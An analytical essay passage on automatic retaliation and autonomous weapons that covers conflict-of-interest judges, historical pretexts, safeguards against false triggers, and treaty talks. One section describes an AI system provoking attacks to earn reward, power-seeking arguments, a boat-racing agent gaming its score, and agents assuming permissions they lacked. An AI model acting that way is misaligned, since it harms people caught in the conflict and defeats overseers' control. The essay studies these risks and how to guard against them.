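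### Who should decide whether the condition holds

Under an old legal maxim, nobody should be a judge in their own cause. The maxim applies here because anyone who gains power when a condition is met has a reason to want it met.

An impartial judge would hold the boats to the usual threshold, *W* / (*W* + *L*). Suppose the judge also gains a benefit *B* from firing, whether or not the attack was real. Firing then looks worthwhile to the judge when

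*p* > (*W* − *B*) / (*W* + *L*).

If responding to a false attack does nine times as much harm (*W*) as failing to respond to a real one (*L*), an impartial judge should be 90% sure the attack is real before responding. If the judge also gains a benefit (*B*) from responding, whether or not the attack is real, and *B* is worth four times *L*, the threshold falls to 50%. If *B* is as large as *W*, the judge needs no evidence at all. The judge can still be sincere, since people often find evidence more convincing when it supports what they want.

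In 1971, General John Lavelle took over the US Seventh Air Force, whose fighters escorted unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over North Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*, the escorts could bomb only if the enemy fired at American aircraft or activated radar against them.

In *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, Clodfelter (2026) describes how this condition weakened. In November 1971 Lavelle's crews bombed two airfields in preplanned raids. Lavelle said the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had advised one of the raids, expecting the defenders to fire. They did fire, so the raids arguably fitted the rule. North Vietnam then linked its radars, which let missile crews switch on their own radar only for an instant before launching. Lavelle concluded that enemy radar was now active against every American aircraft over the North,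 and that the condition was therefore always met.

On 23 January 1972 a crew reported that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction". He later said he meant that the radars had reacted. The report form had no box for radar, so analysts entered anti-aircraft fire instead. An intelligence sergeant wrote to his senator about the false reports, and Lavelle lost his command. The Senate Armed Services Committee held him responsible, but Clodfelter argues that he broke no rule and that his superiors wanted a broad reading of the rules.

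Even on Clodfelter's account, the officer who wanted to bomb also decided whether he was allowed to, and in about six months a limited rule had become a standing permission. Lavelle had a good reason to want that permission, because missiles were killing American crews. A judge with no stake in those crews might have been too slow to protect them. That risk is a strong reason to let commanders judge immediate self-defence, but a much weaker reason to let them decide when to bomb an airfield.

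Governments have the same incentive, and fewer people can overrule them. In *It's a bad rap for him*, Moss and Nichter quote President Nixon asking in autumn 1971 for "any kind of a provocation" that would justify bombing. He proposed saying that the North Vietnamese had shot at American planes, and asked, "Who's gonna prove they didn't?"

Congress could in principle have been the separate judge, but it depended on the executive for evidence. Senate inquiries in 1968 and 1975 both had to work from the NSA's official chronology of the Tonkin incident, which used only six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports about 4 August.

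One advantage of an AI model is that it has no career to protect or election to win. A program that only scores radar readings gains nothing from a high score. The concern that an AI would stage or provoke an attack applies mainly to a system that both decides whether an attack has occurred and controls the events leading up to it.

Suppose engineers train the boats' software in a simulator and reward it for driving hostile vessels out of the strait. The boats may shoot only after someone fires on them, and simulated coastguards fire at anything that comes within 300 metres. Runs in which the boats drift that close will earn more reward, so training will make the boats approach more often, even if nobody programs in a desire for power. Some researchers argue more broadly that a capable system might seek extra authority because it helps with almost any goal.

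The observed behaviour is more limited. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found an unintended way to score, circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets. It repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored human players. In 2026 OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as granting permission they did not have. Neither case involved staging an event to gain more authority, and there is no public record of an AI weapon doing so.

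### Would automation make pretexts more dangerous?

The plotters at Mukden and Mainila started their wars without automation. The main reason to think automation would add to the danger is that it removes the delay in which someone might expose the pretext.

Delay does little good if the people in charge want war. Finland contradicted the Mainila story within two days, but this made no difference to Stalin. In August 1964, nearly eleven hours passed between the end of the supposed battle and the first take-off, but McNamara spent much of that time looking for confirmation of the attack.

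Six weeks later, waiting for evidence averted a strike. On 18 September two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same gulf. The destroyers took no return fire, and the North Vietnamese navy had told its ships to avoid provocation. The Joint Chiefs first proposed bombing oil depots around Hanoi and Haiphong. Bundy recounts in *Memorandum for the Record* that Johnson doubted the evidence. His government cancelled the preparatory strike orders and waited overnight for a search, which found nothing. Even then, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said there was a 99% chance that vessels had been there.

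Johnson already had his resolution by September, so he had less to gain from an attack, which fits the argument about beneficiaries. But the first reports were also more cautious than in August, and he did not want to escalate while South Vietnam's government was so fragile. Whatever his reasons for holding back, he would have had no time to doubt the attack if the radar contacts had automatically triggered a strike.

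Automation also reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. More than two dozen officers took part in the Mukden plot or knew about it, and word got out. Lavelle's bombing stopped because one sergeant wrote a letter. Someone who wanted to set off the six boats would need only a speedboat, a rifle and a jammer.

A machine would sometimes have done better than people. Neither destroyer was hit on 4 August, so a machine that required hull damage before retaliating would not have sent the bombers, and election worries could not have affected its assessment. At Mukden, though, the rail was broken, so a machine following the Kwantung Army's plan could have started the counter-attack before the consul had heard about the explosion.

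## Which safeguards work against which failure

In June 1980, officers recognised a false attack warning, caused by a faulty chip, because their sensors had detected no missiles. Extra sensors would not have helped at Mukden, where somebody really had blown up the railway. Every common safeguard fails to prevent some kinds of mistake, and most also leave some real attacks unanswered.

### Better evidence

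A shell in flight produces a radar echo, and its impact jolts the hull. The planners of the six boats could start by letting the boats return fire only when radar has tracked a shell into a hull and sensors there have then detected the impact. The fuel leak would then not start a battle, because no shell flew towards the relay boat.

Using sensors that measure different physical effects is the best protection against faults, since a broken shock sensor can't produce a radar track. It also makes forgery harder, because false radar echoes don't shake a hull, although an insider could still alter both readings if they pass through the same computer. It doesn't help when a practice shell lands short and hits a boat, or when a militia fires a shell on purpose, because both readings are correct.

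Some attacks produce only one of the effects. A diver who fixes a mine to the hull leaves no radar track, so the boats would treat the explosion as an accident. Even when an attack produces every effect, requiring a second sensor to detect it adds another chance of missing it. With the independent sensors from the earlier example, a rule that needs both misses about 2% of attacks, but one that needs any two out of three misses only 0.03%. Two of the three would give a false alarm together in only about three hours out of 100 million. A navy that can afford a third kind of sensor can therefore miss few attacks, unless the enemy can blind two kinds at once.

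Waiting for an impact before responding would have ruled out most of the famous false warnings of nuclear attack. It also forces anyone staging an attack to do real damage, but that is a much smaller obstacle when a hole in a patrol boat is enough to trigger a response than when it takes a nuclear explosion.

A defender that waits for the first blow loses whatever that blow destroys. The navy might lose one or two of its six boats before the others fired back, which it could probably accept. A country with missile submarines at sea would keep most of its ability to retaliate, while one that relied on missiles in silos might lose much of it. Iron Dome and the Phalanx can't use this safeguard because they have to intercept a weapon before it hits.

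### Arming, expiry and recall

Suppose the commander arms the boats at dusk, and at dawn a timer on each boat ends that boat's authority to act on its own. A practice shell that hits one at noon then triggers no response. The timer shortens the period in which a mistake can happen, but it doesn't help the boats assess the evidence better during the night. It is only a modest obstacle to forgers and militias, who would probably choose a tense night anyway, and an insider who arms the boats can choose the night too.

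One drawback is that an attack may come when nobody has armed the boats. Even if they are armed, the commander can't renew their authority while the radio is jammed, so an enemy who knows about the timer can jam the radio until the authority expires at dawn and then attack. A longer timer makes this harder but leaves more time for accidents.

Recall can work against any false trigger, because the commander doesn't need to know whether an accident, a forger or a militia caused it. But the commander must discover the mistake in time, reach the weapon and want to stop it. The boats' rule makes reaching the weapon nearly impossible, because the boats have authority only when the link is dead. The navy could give them a separate receiver for a powerful low-frequency broadcast, which would be harder to jam and would need to carry only one coded word. Recall can also fail when communication is possible,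 as at Mukden, where the cabinet could reach the army but could not make it stop.

A recall code can cancel a justified counterattack as easily as a mistaken one, so an enemy who stole it could stop the boats from firing back. Making the boats wait for a possible recall also gives the enemy time to attack them again.

### Limiting what the machine may do

The planners could instead leave the trigger unchanged and reduce what it authorises. They might allow the boats to shoot at incoming shells, lay smoke and withdraw, but not to fire at another vessel.

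This lowers how certain the boats must be of an attack before they respond, which was 90% when they could shell a ferry by mistake. If a wrong reaction (*W*) would do half as much harm as losing the patrol (*L*), the threshold *W* / (*W* + *L*) falls to 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%. The boats can then respond to attacks they would have ignored under the 90% threshold.

The same limit reduces the harm from all three kinds of false trigger, and it gives a militia that wants a war much less reason to stage an attack. But the gun that fired on the boats survives and can fire again. An enemy who knew that the boats always withdrew could drive them out of the strait with a few rounds.

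Defensive weapons can kill the wrong people, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in what its crew believed was self-defence. Reversible actions, such as blocking network traffic, are safer where they are available, but if the block cuts off a hospital, a patient may suffer before an administrator restores the connection.

### A separate judge and human confirmation

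General Lavelle decided for himself whether North Vietnamese radar had met the condition for bombing. A navy could avoid this by having an officer from another command, with no stake in the patrol's success, decide whether an attack had happened. In an automated system, the software that scores the evidence should have no control over where the boats go, and its developers should not reward it for clearing the strait.

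A separate judge is the safeguard best suited to a pretext created by the people who hold the authority. It does little against a militia, because the judge receives the same evidence of real gunfire. The judge also needs evidence that those people don't control, which Congress lacked after the Tonkin incident. With that evidence, the judge may also catch some accidents and forgeries.

If jamming cuts the boats off from the judge, they must either hold their fire, which protects the attacker, or decide for themselves whether to shoot, which removes the safeguard.

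Asking a person to confirm the attack can expose an accident, a forgery or a pretext, because a person can ask questions nobody programmed. Johnson could wait overnight for a search before responding to the reported naval attack of September 1964, but the Patriot crew had only about a minute, so their presence added very little.

AI can weaken human confirmation even when a person formally makes the decision. NTI argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control is if leaders depend on an AI's assessment, or if AI has sped up events so much that they have to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes a similar problem with conventional weapons, where autonomy is most useful when communications fail, but in those conditions current AI is dangerously fragile and no person is available to stop a mistake.

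Requiring human confirmation does the most harm when an attack is very fast or cuts the link to the person who must confirm. It does much less harm if a machine handles the urgent defence and a person decides on anything further. For example, the boats could intercept shells immediately, and an admiral could decide the next morning whether to attack the port that the enemy had come from.

| Safeguard | Misread trigger | Spoofed trigger | Manufactured trigger | Cost in real attacks |
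|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for different physical effects | Strong against faults, weak against innocent events | Fairly strong, unless one computer holds all the data | No help | Misses attacks that produce only some effects |
| Waiting for impact | Strong | Fairly strong if sensors measure the impact directly | Makes staging costlier | The first blow may destroy the means of reply |
| Arming by a person, with expiry | Less time for mistakes | Slight help | Little help, none if an insider does the arming | No reply while disarmed or after the timer ends |
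| Recall | Strong if there is time and a link | The same, but an enemy may jam the link | Fails if the person with the code wants the war | An enemy with the code can cancel the reply |
| Defensive or reversible acts only | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm and weakens the motive | The attacker may escape punishment |
| Separate judge | Some help | Some help, with independent evidence | Strong against insiders, weak against outsiders | No reply if the judge is unreachable |
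| Human confirmation | Strong with time and independent evidence | The same | Moderate | Too slow for some attacks, impossible without a link |

Limiting the AI's authority is the only one of these safeguards that helps against every false trigger without requiring spare minutes or a working communications link. It also weakens deterrence the most.

### Genuine orders and false evidence

Nuclear states have spent decades protecting a very powerful force that a few people control. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) proposes adapting their safeguards to other military AI. Officers can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. If perfectly obedient machines replaced these officers, whoever captured the top of the chain of command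 could control the whole force, whether that was a hacker, an officer planning a coup, or an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended.

Torges describes three kinds of safeguard:

- Integrity of command ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. Its main tools are cryptographic authentication and better protection for the systems that carry orders.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach, and avoids giving the whole force the same vulnerability.
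- Soundness of command checks the orders themselves. More than one party might have to approve the use of the force, or those lower down might be able to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

These safeguards mostly address bad orders from above, whereas a false trigger comes through the sensors. Integrity of command does very little to stop a false trigger, because the boats are following a genuine standing order. Authentication helps with evidence only when the evidence is sent as a message. If one boat reports a hit to the others, a digital signature can show which boat sent the report, but not whether a shell hit that boat.

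Containment can limit the consequences of a mistaken shot, though it doesn't prevent one. If each boat may fire only at one vessel within two kilometres, a false trigger can't start an attack across the whole strait. The boats also need to avoid sharing a vulnerability. Six boats running the same AI model may all mistake the same forged echo for a shell, in which case requiring two of them to agree adds almost no protection. Strict limits on reach can also weaken the defence against a real attack, since eight vessels could overwhelm boats that may each shoot at only one.

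Soundness of command comes closest to solving the problem, but it can stop a false trigger only if a second party assesses the evidence of an attack before the AI responds. Two officers who approve arming the boats on Monday can judge whether the rule is sensible, but not whether somebody attacked the boats on Thursday. Assessing Thursday's evidence takes time and communications.

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity of command and containment, which protect their control, but often to resist soundness of command, which constrains them. If so, armed forces will readily adopt the safeguard that does least against false triggers and resist the one that could do the most.

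### Which rules would apply

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive covers the six boats because it makes no exception for an autonomous weapon that waits until someone attacks it. Such a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from its operator. A boat that has lost contact can't get that input, so it would have to stop.

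The directive's waiver for supervised defensive weapons would not cover a machine that struck the attacker's home port, even if an operator were watching. Another AI system could not serve as that operator, because the Pentagon defines an operator as a person (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*).

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions in the revised directive, which is now overdue. The president's memorandum ordering the revision also requires that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to a Small Wars Journal summary (2026). That requirement would not rule out a mistaken attack, such as autonomous boats shelling a ferry after a misread trigger.

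US law is clearer about nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision to use them. A computer that launched missiles by itself would conflict with this policy even if a president had approved its program years before, but officers following advance orders would not, because they would be taking the action themselves. The provision is only a statement of policy and carries no penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in all lethal decisions. That might not stop the boats, because arming them could count as involvement.

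On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't settle whether arming an automatic retaliation system counts as making that decision. A government with such a system could say that its leader made the decision when he armed it, but critics could fairly reply that nobody decided anything after the evidence of an attack arrived. The statement also covers only nuclear weapons, and Russia was not a party to it.

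UN resolutions have more support but don't bind anyone. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, urged states to begin negotiating binding rules immediately. The General Assembly also adopted a resolution that autumn on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It called for human control, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

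### The talks in Geneva

The most detailed international text is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by government experts who met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon can still fit this description if a person set the parameters of its targets. The boats therefore fit, because they identify the vessel that shot at them.

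A nuclear dead hand might not fit a definition of autonomous weapons based on target selection. If planners have already chosen the coordinates of every target, the machine determines only when to fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)* (Peys, 2025) uses a definition closer to conditional authority, since the weapon starts a strike itself in response to its sensors and the user doesn't choose the precise timing. But even this definition requires a general profile of the target, and a list of coordinates isn't one. Rules about who selects the target can therefore miss a machine that is dangerous because it decides whether an attack has happened.

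Several measures in the December draft would improve the boats. States were to limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements. They were also to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, or else build it to deactivate or destroy itself. Only the second option would work after the radio failed.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. It kept a description of autonomous weapons and the need for human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. All four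 dropped properties would help an investigator find out why a trigger was met.

The narrower scope matters for conditional authority because the final text leaves out the law that bears most directly on whether there was an attack. Humanitarian law restricts what the boats may shoot at, for example by protecting civilians. A different body of law, including the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs.

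Some governments also read the remaining requirement of human control loosely. According to a United Nations transcript from the end of the experts' talks, Turkey said the requirement should not be read as calling for constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia said that each state should decide the form of control for itself, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On either view, a government could argue that arming the boats was sufficient human control.

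On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to keep working on rules and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the members did not commit to making anything binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even a successful accord might not cover automatic retaliation unless it addresses weapons whose targets people have chosen in advance.

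### Reviews, agreements and verification

A government can look for these weaknesses in its own forces without waiting for a treaty. NTI proposes that every nuclear-armed state conduct nuclear fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It wants new reviews to consider AI, because older ones could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

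Such a review could find many misread and spoofed triggers in advance. Reviewers could feed old test data into a warning display, cut several communication lines at once, or ask a team of hackers to forge an attack. Manufactured triggers would be harder to find because the equipment would be working properly, so reviewers would have to examine who benefits when the condition is met and who else would see the evidence. A government could keep the findings secret and ignore them, though it would have strong reasons of its own to fix a fault that might start a nuclear war.

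Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. To cover automatic retaliation, such an agreement would at least have to define a human decision as one that a person makes after the evidence arrives. It could also require a person to take a physical step before any launch, such as closing a switch that software can't operate.

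The strongest objection to a ban on automatic launch is that nobody could reliably verify it. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but the difference between a computer that advises an officer and one that launches may be a few lines of code. A government could show inspectors one program and install another after they left. It would also be reluctant to show them the real program, for fear of revealing its weaknesses.

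A physical switch would be easier to check than software, though an inspector might still miss a hidden cable that bypasses it. States could also watch one another's exercises for launches that seemed to involve no crew. These checks would catch careless violations but probably not those of a determined government.

Even so, an unverifiable ban could be worth having. A state that wants an automatic system to deter its enemies has to tell them about it, which would reveal the violation. The ban would be hardest to enforce against a government that wanted the system for the reason Perimeter's designers gave, to reassure its own leaders that they could safely wait.
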